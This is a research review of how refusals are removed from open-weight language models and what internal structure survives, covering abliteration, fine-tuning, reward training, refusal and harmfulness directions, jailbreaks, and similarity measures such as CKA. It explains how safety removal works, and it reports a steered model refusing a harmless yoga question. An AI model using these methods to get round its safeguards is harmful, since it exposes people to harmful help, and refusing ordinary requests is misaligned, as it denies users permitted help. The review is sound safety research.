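# How much internal structure survives when refusals are removed from open-weight language models

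## What are safety-removed models, and what could survive in them?

A safety-removed model is a language model altered to answer requests its developer trained it to refuse. Most are made from open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the weights) anyone can download, run and change. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a survey of the field, applies the term "open-weight" to any model weights available on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, whatever their licence. A closed model runs behind its developer's interface, and the developer can restrict or withdraw it. Nobody can recall published weights, as *Guardrails Under Test*, an article on terrorist misuse of AI, points out.

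The aligned model is the chat model as the developer released it, with its refusals intact. A derivative is any model that people make from a released model by editing its weights, training it further or merging it with others. When a derivative stops refusing, the developer's safety training no longer works as intended, but it may still have left traces inside the model. How much of it remains is harder to establish than whether the model still refuses.

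### From request to answer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (32 of them in Llama-3.1-8B, a much-studied model from Meta). Each layer has an attention block, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token's vector separately. Neither block replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it on:

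*new vector = old vector + attention update + feed-forward update*

Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, so what an early layer writes stays available to later ones unless something cancels it. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it and starts again. The intermediate vectors are the model's activations, or states. They change from one input to the next, while the weights stay the same.

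A chat template shows the model whose turn it is, using fixed tokens that surround the user's request and end by handing the turn to the assistant. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the request's last token is the first position where the model can use the whole request. The template's last token, which in Llama-3.1 is just a line break, comes slightly later, and there the model computes the first token of its answer. The distinction matters because Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) measured at both positions in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* and got quite different results.

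### How a model learns to refuse

Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. At that stage, the model can continue a document but doesn't consistently answer questions or decline them. It learns these habits in post-training, which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes as the techniques developers apply after the initial training.

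Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example answers. The developer supplies requests *x* with answers *y*, and the training adjusts the weights to make each token of the answer more probable given the request and the preceding tokens. It minimises −Σ log π(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₍<ₜ₎), where π is the probability the model assigns. In training by reward, the model generates its own answers, a grader scores them, and the training adjusts the weights to make the kinds of answer that scored well more probable. The grader may itself be a model trained on human preferences. Developers can use either method to train a model to refuse, by giving it examples of refusals or by rewarding it for refusing.

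Both methods can update every weight, but many people use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which needs fewer computing resources. It keeps each original weight matrix *W* fixed and learns a correction *BA*, the product of two thin matrices. A square matrix with 4,096 rows has about 16.8 million weights, while a rank-16 correction to it has 131,072 adjustable numbers, under 1% as many. LoRA therefore limits the form a change to the weights can take, but it doesn't comparably limit how much the model's behavior can change.

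### Three routes to a model that does not refuse

In *Behind Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) removed refusals from two aligned models, one with seven billion parameters and one with eight billion, using three methods on each.

Weight editing, usually called abliteration, involves no training. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) provided its basis by locating a refusal direction, which is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and on harmless requests. Abliteration changes the matrices that write into the residual stream so that they can no longer write along that direction.

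Training on compliant answers uses supervised fine-tuning to make the model imitate answers to harmful requests. The training objective is the same one that was used to train the model to decline them.

Training by reward uses harmful requests without sample answers. The model writes several answers to each request, a grader gives higher scores to those that comply more fully, and the training makes answers with above-average scores more likely. *Bait* (2026), a paper about defending against this training, rates it as more destructive (meaning more dangerous to others) than harmful imitation. Because the model learns from its own answers, it can lose its refusals while keeping its abilities.

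All three routes brought Kabir and Tiganj's models close to the top of a five-point scale of harmful compliance. The six results look similar on that score, but they are interesting mainly for how they differ in other ways. Outside the laboratory, people also mix the routes by fine-tuning models that others have already abliterated and by merging the weights of derivatives.

Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals unintentionally. Qi (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, reported that training on benign and commonly used datasets could degrade a model's safety, though less than adversarial examples did. Cao and colleagues later made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight aligned models using five ordinary datasets, and found that compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points in 84 of them. General instruction-following examples usually weakened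 refusals, while school mathematics problems and medical exam questions mostly did not. Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, refused to explain how to rob a bank both before and after training on the mathematics problems. It answered after the same amount of training on general instructions, although neither dataset contained anything to suggest that robbing banks is acceptable.

### How many there are

Counts of these models have risen fast, although sources count slightly different sets of models. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR story from May, put the number of abliterated models on Hugging Face at over 6,000, up from about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026) reported more than 6,500 for July, using a somewhat wider set of labels.

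Those tallies rely on how model-makers label their own uploads. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) instead used a language model to classify 17,727 candidate repositories (a repository is one uploaded package, usually holding one model). It kept 12,360, published between January 2024 and early March 2026. Only 3,471 of these are original modified models. Another 8,164 are compressed copies, 547 are merges and 178 are datasets. Compression here mostly means quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits so that the model fits on a home computer. The 3,471 originals are the relevant count for studying what has changed inside these models, because a compressed copy repeats an existing edit with some rounding error. The number of new originals per month rose from about 89 to about 338 after an automated abliteration tool appeared in November 2025.

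10a Labs acknowledge weaknesses in the sorting. Nobody checked the classifier against human judgement, and the metadata for 21% of the originals doesn't show which technique the maker used. Keyword searches also miss models whose makers don't advertise what they did. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) tried instead to identify safety-removed models by modelling the relations among models, such as which were fine-tuned, merged or compressed from others. According to 10a Labs, they arrived at about 11,000.

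*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) provides some evidence on whether the labels are accurate. Sokhansanj collected 8,608 repositories up to September 2025, with a total of 43.1 million recorded downloads, and gave 50 unsafe prompts to a small selection of models. The modified models complied with 80.0% of the prompts on average, and the unmodified ones with 19.2%.

The gap is large enough that its direction is not in doubt, but both averages are rough. They come from 20 modified and 5 unmodified models, and the 20 were not a random sample, since the selection favoured large and recent models, one from each family. Partial compliance counted as compliance. One of the five unmodified models complied with 39% of the prompts, which raises the baseline; the other four average about 14%. The 80% average can't be taken as the compliance rate of all 8,608 models. Some of those may never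 have lost their refusals, since the search terms used to find them included "roleplay" and "unlock".

### Four things that could survive

*Guardrails Under Test* warns that guardrails which "sit in a thin layer above a capable model" will probably always be removable. Many people think of safety training this way, and they may be right, but it is unclear what "thin" is supposed to measure.

Suppose, as a toy example, that one number in the residual stream, *a*, tracks how harmful a request is. A later layer computes *b* = *ka*, and the model refuses whenever *b* passes some threshold. Someone could stop the refusals by setting *k* to zero or by altering the early layers so that *a* is always zero. Both derivatives would get the same result on a test that counts refusals. But the first still computes harmfulness exactly as before, though the result no longer triggers refusals, while the second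 has lost the distinction between harmful and harmless requests and everything that relied on it, such as the ability to say, when asked, whether a request is harmful.

So "what survives?" needs an object, and there are at least four candidates.

**The weights.** Subtracting the aligned model's weights from the derivative's gives the weight delta. An edit is shallow in this sense if the delta is small, touches few matrices or has low rank. Abliteration is about as shallow as possible in rank, because removing one direction from what a matrix writes is a rank-one change to that matrix. But the size of a delta is a poor guide to its effects. In the toy model, a model that always refuses harmful requests and one that never does differ in a single number. Conversely, in a model built like Llama, one could absorb the scale factors of the normalisation layers into neighbouring matrices, then rotate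 the residual stream and turn every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match. Nearly every weight would be different, but the model would give the same answers.

**The geometry of the activations.** This comparison uses the two models' activations on the same inputs to test whether requests that lie close together in the aligned model also do so in the derivative. A standard score for this, centered kernel alignment (CKA), runs from 0 to 1 and ignores rotations, so the rotated model just described would score 1. By this measure, an edit is shallow if the score stays near 1 through most of the layers. Kabir and Tiganj's reward-trained models stayed fairly close to the aligned ones in the early layers and diverged mainly in the later ones. Their abliterated Llama model began to diverge much earlier. So even an edit of very low rank can have more than a slight effect once it passes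 through the network. Because CKA summarises the whole pattern of activations, the score may stay high even when one important direction is lost.

**Information that can be read out.** A probe is a simple classifier that uses a model's activations to predict something about the input, such as whether a request is harmful. One can fit a new probe on the derivative, or take a probe fitted on the aligned model and apply it unchanged, which is called a frozen probe. On the rotated model, a frozen probe would generally fail but a new one would work as well as ever, because the information is all still there in a different place. When a frozen probe still works, the information has survived in a form that the old readout can use. Cao and colleagues found this at the request's last token. In the fine-tuned models with weakened refusals, the median shift in activations at that token was 0.54 of the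 distance between the average harmful request and the average harmless one in the aligned model, yet the frozen probe separated harmful from harmless requests about as well as before. This held even for the 18 models in which training could change every weight, so an edit can change the weights extensively and still have little effect on the readout.

**The causal role of that information.** A probe can show that a model's states carry a piece of information, but the model may never use it. Cao and colleagues use "decodable" only to describe what the states carry, not what the model does with it. Testing whether the information affects behaviour requires changing it and observing the result. Arditi and colleagues did this for the refusal direction. When they removed it from the activations, chat models that had refused nearly all harmful requests refused far fewer, and when they added it,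 the models refused harmless ones.

A causal role is always a role in a particular behaviour. When Kabir and Tiganj asked their reward-trained models to judge harmful requests, the models rated them as policy violations about as firmly as the aligned models did, yet they complied with such requests when asked directly. The information presumably still drives the judgement but no longer controls the answer, although a rating is only behaviour, so confirming this would take an intervention like Arditi's. An edit is shallow in this last sense if it breaks a connection that a small repair can restore. In the toy model, returning *k* to its old value restores every refusal if the edit changed *k*, but no value of *k* will restore them if the edit changed *a*.

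## How does an aligned model represent harm and refusal?

The toy model above stored harmfulness in one number and refusal in another. The two are hard to tell apart in a real chat model because an aligned model refuses nearly every harmful request and almost no harmless ones, so anything inside it that correlates with harm also correlates with refusal. Researchers learned to switch refusals on and off before they knew whether they were changing the model's representation of harm or of refusal.

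### The refusal direction

A direction in the residual stream is a vector with as many entries as the stream. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* introduced the standard method for finding the direction that governs refusal. Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded its activations at the template tokens between the instruction and the answer. For each layer and each of those tokens, they computed the difference of means *r*, which is the average activation on harmful instructions minus the average on harmless ones.

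This yields a candidate for each combination of layer and token. They tested the candidates on a further 32 instructions of each kind and kept the one that best stopped refusals when removed and best caused refusals when added, with little other change in behaviour. They therefore chose the refusal direction partly by its effect on behaviour, as well as by a statistical contrast.

Removing and adding have exact meanings here. Write *r̂* for *r* scaled to length 1. Removal replaces every activation *x*, at every layer and token, with

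*x*′ = *x* − (*r̂*·*x*)*r̂*

which leaves nothing along *r̂*. (Abliteration makes the same change permanent by editing the weights.) Addition replaces *x* with *x* + *r*, but only at the layer that *r* came from.

Removal reduced refusals and addition caused unwarranted ones across 13 chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. After the addition, for instance, Gemma 7B declined to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

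They concluded that the direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal. The case for sufficiency is good, but necessity seems to depend on the model and the setting. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, Llama-2 7B with the direction removed gave harmful answers 79.9% of the time without its default system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation), but only 22.6% of the time with it. For Qwen 7B, the system prompt made little difference. If most of Llama's other responses were refusals, the model must have produced them without using *r̂*.

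### Separating harm from refusal

The difference of means can't show why the model gave the yoga answer. The added vector may have made the model treat yoga as harmful, or it may have made the model refuse, with talk of danger following because refusals usually continue that way.

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied this using cases where an aligned model errs, either by accepting a harmful instruction or by refusing a harmless one. They took activations at the last token of the instruction and the last token of the template. At each position, they tested whether the activations for these errors were closer to those for harmful instructions the model refused or to those for harmless instructions it accepted.

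Zhao and colleagues found that harmful instructions the model accepted clustered with other harmful instructions at the end of the instruction, but with accepted harmless ones at the end of the template. Harmless instructions that the model refused clustered with other harmless instructions at the earlier position and with refused harmful ones at the later position. So the activations sort by harmfulness at the end of the instruction and by the coming response at the end of the template.

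The harmfulness direction is the difference of means at the earlier position. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction is only about 0.1, so the two are nearly perpendicular. But adding either one to the activations for a harmless instruction makes the model refuse, so a test that only counts refusals can't distinguish them.

Zhao and colleagues built a task in which recognising harm and refusing should lead to opposite answers. After each instruction, they asked whether it could cause harm and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if not. In their illustration, an unaltered model answers "No" about a cake and "Certainly" about a bomb. Adding the harmfulness direction changes the cake answer to "Certainly", and subtracting it changes the bomb answer to "No". Adding the refusal direction leaves the cake answer at "No".

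*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* takes the unchanged cake answer as a sign that the refusal direction doesn't alter the model's judgement of harm. The bomb answer complicates this reading, because adding the direction changed it from "Certainly" to "No". If that answer reflected a judgement, a direction that causes refusals would also make bombs seem harmless. More plausibly, the direction favours negative replies to any question, in which case the cake answer doesn't show much about judgement either way. When the authors presented the work on the forum LessWrong under the same title, a reader made the related objection that answering "No" to a question is not declining to answer it, so the direction may not mediate refusal in the full sense. The authors replied that the name "refusal direction" is mainly functional, and that the direction may work in a shallow way by eliciting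 the tokens that models use to refuse.

The evidence for the harmfulness direction is better, because moving a model's activations along it changes the model's reported judgement both ways. This direction also explains some jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals. Several types that Zhao and colleagues studied suppressed the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stayed high. A detector built on the harmfulness signal in Qwen2 correctly classified 75% of persuasion-style jailbreaks, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained for the task. *HARC* (2026) also found that harmfulness and refusal are separable directions in aligned models.

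### One direction or several?

Later work has disputed the "single direction" in Arditi and colleagues' title. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by optimisation instead of averaging. They started from a random vector and adjusted it to lower the sum of three penalties. The first is high when the model still refuses harmful requests after the direction is removed, the second when it still answers harmless requests after the direction is added, and the third when removing the direction changes its answers to harmless requests. The resulting directions controlled refusal about as well as the difference of means and did less damage to the model's other behaviour. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, removing them lowered performance by 40% less on average.

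They then looked for whole regions of such directions. A cone with basis vectors *b*₁, …, *b*ₙ contains every combination λ₁*b*₁ + … + λₙ*b*ₙ in which no λ is negative. In the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested, they found cones of up to five dimensions whose directions control refusal. As dimensions are added, more of the sampled directions work poorly, and this decline is faster in smaller models.

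A single refusal mechanism could produce this result, so it doesn't show that the model has up to five. Suppose that a later layer measures the component of the residual stream *x* along a fixed vector *w*, and that the model refuses whenever *w*·*x* is large enough. Adding enough of any vector with a positive component along *w* will then cause refusals. Two vectors at 45° to *w*, on opposite sides of it, are perpendicular to each other, and every direction in the two-dimensional cone they span also causes refusals. If the signal lies along *w*, removing either vector cuts it by half, which may be enough to stop many refusals. A search like Wollschläger and colleagues' would find the cone but wouldn't show that all its directions act through the same mechanism.

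In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern. They computed separate difference-of-means directions for 11 kinds of refusal in three chat models. Some kinds concern safety, such as hate speech or help with crimes. Others occur when a request is incomplete, needs an ability the model lacks, or treats the model as a person. In Gemma 2 9B, the directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another, and a few pairs were close to perpendicular.

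Adding the directions still had nearly the same effect. The test set held equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, and the unaltered model refused half of them. In Gemma, each of the 11 directions raised refusals to at least 92% on the harmful prompts and 93% on the harmless ones. Those figures alone would be weak evidence, since most directions look alike when added strongly enough, but Joad and colleagues also found roughly the same trade-off between the two refusal rates at lower strengths. The wording of the responses differed. The direction from requests that treat the model as a person produced reminders that it isn't human, and the direction from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion. The one clear exception to the similar effect on refusal rates was in Qwen 7B, where the incomplete-request direction left both rates about where they had started.

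Removing the directions revealed much larger differences between them. On a pool of harmful prompts that the unaltered models refused, removing a single category's direction turned between 0% and 14% of refusals into answers in Gemma, between 14% and 39% in Llama 3, and between 1% and 74% in Qwen. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories turned 81%, 70% and 87% of refusals into answers, respectively.

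The one-reader model explains most of this. If each category's direction is the sum of a shared part along *w* and an equally long part of its own, perpendicular to *w* and to the other categories' parts, then any two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5. Adding any of them raises *w*·*x*, so they all cause refusals. Removing one direction erases the signal along *w* for requests in its own category but only halves it for the others. Removing the average of all 11 erases it for every category. The parts specific to each category can affect how the model words its refusal.

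Joad and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with sparse autoencoders, which are learned dictionaries that rewrite activations as a few interpretable features. They found a small core of features that recur across the categories and a long tail of features specific to one or a few. Two of their results are hard to reconcile, though. They report that removing a safety direction makes safety refusals collapse while 30% to 50% of the other kinds persist, yet on the pooled prompts the direction from their core safety set converted only 2% to 14% of refusals.

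Perpendicular directions need not be independent. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one from the activations, the other also weakened in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter condition, representational independence, under which removing either direction must leave the activations' cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer. Several directions approximately met this condition and still controlled refusal, though each additional one worked less well. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these directions together stopped more refusals, and removing four or more stopped more than removing the difference-of-means direction did.

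This is the best evidence for several mechanisms, but it isn't decisive. The two vectors at 45° to *w* would also come close to meeting the condition, since removing one leaves the other intact, and removing both would stop more refusals than removing either alone. The condition rules out one direction acting only through the other, but both could still act through the same later component. Wollschläger and colleagues also acknowledge that they optimised all their directions towards the same target answers, which may have limited how distinct the mechanisms they found could be.

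Many vectors can trigger refusal, but one well-chosen vector can remove most of it, so the number of refusal directions depends on which effect is used to count them. The number of separate computations that lead to a refusal is still unknown.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, November 2026) raises further doubt about what all these vectors control. It examines factual questions that a model can't answer, where the model either refuses or makes something up. In Qwen3-1.7B, Kazei found three directions, 50° to 81° apart. Pushing the activations along any of them made most invented answers start with the opening words of a refusal instead. Only about a third of these responses went on to refuse, and the rest returned to answering. Forcing the same opening words without changing the activations produced the same proportion of refusals. These are not safety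 refusals and the model is small, but the result fits Zhao and colleagues' suggestion that the refusal direction mostly elicits certain tokens.

### Models that reason before answering

An ordinary chat model has to choose between refusing and complying by the time it starts its answer, which is why a direction measured just before that point can affect refusal so strongly. Reasoning models first write a chain of thought, often hundreds of words long, and could make the choice at any point in it.

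In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) sampled five chains of thought from each of four open-weight reasoning models for each of 1,946 prompts, then sampled five answers from each chain. In all four models, answers that followed the same chain varied much less than answers that followed different chains. This suggests that whether a model refuses is not fully determined before it begins to reason.

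They next looked at prompts where the chain of thought clearly affected whether the model refused, and restarted the reasoning after each sentence. In a Llama model trained to imitate the larger DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence often determined the outcome. On a question about identity theft, the model nearly always complied if it began by trying to figure out how someone might commit it, but refused all 15 times if it began by noting that someone was asking how to commit it. In GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI trained to reason about its safety policies, the outcome settled more gradually.

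Removing a refusal direction still increased compliance in all four models, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models, and scores on harmless reasoning tests typically fell by 5% to 30%. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that refusal is harder to separate cleanly from general ability in these models. Reasoning may not be the only cause, because the models also differ in how they came to refuse. GPT-OSS had explicit safety training, while two of the others learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1 and had no documented safety training of their own.

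### What safety training adds

In 2024, several groups asked how much safety training changes, and each found the change to be small by a different measure.

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, trained GPT-2 medium, an early and small language model, to produce less toxic text. They used direct preference optimisation, which shows a model pairs of continuations and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. To see what changed, they used the fact that a feed-forward block's update is a weighted sum:

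update = Σᵢ σ(*x*·*k*ᵢ) *v*ᵢ

Each key vector *k*ᵢ determines, through a non-linear function σ, how strongly the block responds to the residual stream *x*, and the block then writes the matching value vector *v*ᵢ. Before training the model, Lee and colleagues identified value vectors that promote insults and obscenities.

Training GPT-2 to avoid toxic wording more than halved its toxicity score, from 0.453 to 0.208, yet every set of weights kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its values before training. The toxic value vectors remained, but many tiny changes in earlier layers had together shifted the residual stream so that it no longer matched their keys. Enlarging seven of those keys brought the score back to 0.458. In this model, then, training bypassed the ability to produce toxic text without removing it. Toxic wording in GPT-2 differs greatly from refusal in a modern chat model,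 however, so the result is better evidence that training can work this way than of how often it does.

*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) examined how safety training changes a model's weights. Most of its experiments used a small model trained on an artificial language, in which a task and its object together determine whether an instruction counts as unsafe. The change, Δ*W*, is a feed-forward matrix after safety training minus the same matrix before it. In the late layers, Δ*W* produced large outputs for unsafe inputs and almost none for safe ones, and these outputs lay mostly in directions that the original matrix barely used. As a check, the researchers added varying amounts of Δ*W* to the original matrix. This changed behaviour mainly on unsafe inputs, and adding more than the full amount made refusals more robust. Successful jailbreaks produced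 activations so close to those of safe inputs that Δ*W* had little effect on them.

They found similar clusters of safe and unsafe inputs in Llama 2 and Llama 3, which they compared with Meta's base models (the versions before any post-training). But post-training changes more than safety behavior, so the Llama results can't isolate the effect of safety training as the artificial ones can.

Another measure of smallness is the number of weights that safety depends on. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) scored every weight in two Llama-2 chat models for its importance to refusing harmful requests and, separately, to following ordinary instructions. About 3% of the weights mattered for refusal but not for following instructions, and deleting them raised compliance with harmful requests from zero to over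 90% with little loss of general ability. In a model with seven billion parameters, 3% is some 200 million weights. When Wei and colleagues froze these weights, fine-tuning could still undo the refusals, possibly by creating routes around the frozen weights.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured depth by position in the answer instead. They gave aligned models and their base versions the same harmful answers and compared the probabilities each assigned to each next token. These probabilities differed sharply over the first few tokens and much less afterwards. Consistent with this, Llama-2 7B began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the aligned models were given the start of a harmful answer, their rate of harmful continuations rose from near zero to over 50%.

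Newer experiments suggest that this shallowness comes from the training methods of the time rather than from safety training in general. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared ordinary preference optimisation with a version that trains in stages. Averaged over three models, the staged version suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as the ordinary one between the 20th and 100th tokens of an unsafe answer. The models trained in stages were also better at resisting unsafe continuations when an answer began badly.

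Even when a model's outputs are shallow in this sense, its activations can still carry information about harm that no longer affects what it writes. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer. The activations at those tokens clearly separated harmful from harmless answers, and the separation grew as the answer went on. The activations at the answer's own tokens gave a much weaker signal.

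If safety training adds so little, much of what it relies on should already exist in the base model, and there is some evidence that it does. When Qi and colleagues started two base models' answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama-2 7B and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma 7B. This shows that base models can continue a refusal, a fairly common pattern in ordinary text, but not that they recognise harm, since the same opening might well have led them to refuse harmless requests too.

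Kissane and colleagues (2024) provide more direct evidence about recognition. As Joad and colleagues summarise the result, base models already refuse to a substantial degree, and refusal directions transfer between base models and their chat versions. This requires a base model's activations to differ between harmful and harmless requests along much the same direction as the chat model's, and its later layers to respond to that difference. In the toy model, initial training would have supplied *a* and a small value of *k*, and safety training would mainly have raised *k*. Base models refuse much more weakly than chat models, so most of a chat model's tendency to refuse would still come from the increase in *k*.

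## How can internal change between two models be measured?

If safety training mainly raised *k*, removing refusals may do little more than lower it again. Testing this means comparing two models that share most of their weights and training history. Researchers can compare the models' weights, their outputs, or their activations on the same inputs. They can also copy something from one model into the other and see whether the second model starts to behave like the first. One of these methods can detect a clear change that another misses, so a claim that a derivative has "preserved" its safety representations depends heavily on which method was used.

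### The weight delta

For a single matrix, the weight delta is Δ*W* = *W*′ − *W*. Its size is usually its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) divided by the norm of *W*. Its singular value decomposition describes what it does:

Δ*W* = σ₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + σ₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

Each term takes the input's component along *v*, multiplies it by the singular value σ, and outputs the result along *u*. The rank is the number of terms with nonzero σ.

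Methods for removing refusals differ in the rank of the weight change they produce. Abliteration, in Kabir and Tiganj's notation, gives *W*′ = (*I* − *r̂r̂*ᵀ)*W*, so Δ*W* = −*r̂*(*r̂*ᵀ*W*). This change has rank one, and its *u* is the refusal direction *r̂*, up to sign. A rank-16 LoRA update has at most 16 non-zero singular values, and full fine-tuning has no such limit. Quantising the derivative model afterwards would add a small rounding error to every entry, so in practice one looks for a few singular values that are much larger than the rest.

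The size of the change alone is much less informative. If a matrix with 4,096 rows writes about equally strongly in every direction, deleting one direction removes 1/4,096 of its squared norm, so the change has 1/64, or 1.6%, of the matrix's norm. An edit that small can stop most refusals because of which direction it deletes.

An edit that remains in the weights may not keep its effect. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) reports that much of the refusal behaviour came back when models with refusal edited out were fine-tuned for 1,024 steps on a general instruction dataset, although the training had not reversed the weight edit. The paper estimates that only about 0.1% of the answers in that dataset are explicit refusals. About 420 steps of reward-based training, using a reward model that scored harmful answers low, did not bring the refusals back. Anyone who compared only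 the weights would find the edit in both models and could wrongly conclude that neither refuses.

### Divergence between outputs

The usual measure of how far two models' outputs differ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. After the same text, let *p*(*t*) and *q*(*t*) be the probabilities that the two models give to the next token *t*. Then

KL(*p*‖*q*) = Σₜ *p*(*t*) log [*p*(*t*)/*q*(*t*)]

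which is zero when the models agree exactly and grows as *q* gives low probability to tokens that *p* favours.

Averaging this divergence over an answer can hide a large difference at a single token. Suppose an aligned model opens its answer with a refusal 98% of the time and a derivative does so 2% of the time, and both otherwise use the same alternative opening. The divergence at that token is about 3.7 (using natural logarithms). If the two models agree on the other 99 tokens of a 100-token answer, the average is only 0.04, even though one model usually refuses the request and the other usually doesn't.

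Real chat models show a milder version of this. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, fed the middle-layer activations of the base model Gemma 2 2B into the later layers of its chat version and measured how far the output diverged from the chat model's normal output. The divergence was more than three times as high over the second to tenth tokens of the answers as over whole answers.

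KL divergence reflects every difference in output on the chosen text, whether or not it relates to safety, and does not show where in the model the difference arose. In the toy model, setting *k* to zero and setting *a* to zero give identical outputs, so the divergence between the two resulting models is zero. KL divergence is more useful for scoring experiments that change something inside a model, which is how Minder and colleagues used it.

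### Similarity of activations

To compute CKA, one runs both models on the same *n* inputs and records the activations at a chosen layer and token. Each model's activations form a matrix with one row per input, *X* for the aligned model and *Y* for the derivative. After subtracting each column's average,

CKA(*X*, *Y*) = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖)

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm. This is the linear version, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, recommended for comparing neural networks. Their idea was to measure how similar each pair of inputs is within each model, then compare the two resulting tables. The entries of *XX*ᵀ are the dot products between pairs of inputs in one model, and those of *YY*ᵀ are the same for the other. Multiplying the tables entry by entry and adding up gives exactly ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖². Representational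 similarity analysis (RSA), an older method from neuroscience, also compares such tables but typically uses correlations instead of dot products.

Rotating all the activations or multiplying them by a constant doesn't change CKA, because rotation preserves their dot products and the constant cancels out. Stretching some directions more than others does change it. Kornblith and colleagues defend this sensitivity by proving that a measure unaffected by every invertible linear map gives the same score to any two representations with at least as many dimensions as there are inputs. Such a measure would be useless here, because language model activations have thousands of dimensions and experiments on refusal often use only a few hundred prompts.

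The dependence on scale has a cost, as a small example shows. Suppose the aligned model's activations have three uncorrelated components with variances 4, 2 and 1, and the derivative is identical except that the third component is gone. Up to a common factor that cancels, *X*ᵀ*X* has 4, 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while *Y*ᵀ*Y* and *Y*ᵀ*X* both have 4, 2 and 0. The numerator is 4² + 2² = 20, and the denominator is √21 × √20, so

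CKA = 20 / √(21 × 20) = √(20/21) ≈ 0.976

If only the third component distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, the derivative has lost that distinction completely but still scores 0.976. High similarity therefore can't show that a low-variance safety signal survived.

The third component held a seventh of the variance but contributed only 1/21 of the sum of squares, because CKA squares the variances. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) proves that, in general, CKA depends quadratically on the variance of the disturbed component. If the lost component's variance had been 0.1, the score would have been 0.9998.

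Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, ran this kind of deletion on BERT, an early language model. They removed the principal components of a layer's activations one by one, smallest first, until the measured change exceeded the difference between two BERT models trained from different random starting points. In the last layer, the change measured by CKA didn't exceed that difference until they had deleted 97% of the components. By then, the accuracy of a probe that classified sentences as positive or negative had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. *Normalized Space Alignment* (2024) repeated the test on an image classifier and found that CKA required deleting 99% of the components.

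An alternative, orthogonal Procrustes distance, rotates one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference. In Ding and colleagues' test, it detected the loss after about 85% of components had been removed, when the probe's accuracy was 70%. Another measure, based on canonical correlations, detected the loss after only about 55% had been removed. But that measure also reacts strongly to differences that come only from random initialisation. It placed the seventh layer of one BERT model further from the seventh layer of a differently initialised BERT model than from any other layer in its own model.

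These limits matter because important signals can have low variance. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to classify its inputs by two features, one simple and one complex. The network learned both perfectly and used them in the same way at its output, but the simple feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in the layer before the output and the complex one for about 5%. RSA was also misleading, because a network that computed both features looked much like one that computed only the simple feature. Features learned earlier took up more variance, which partly explains these results. Anything a chat model learns only during safety training is learned late, so it may well account for little of the variance.

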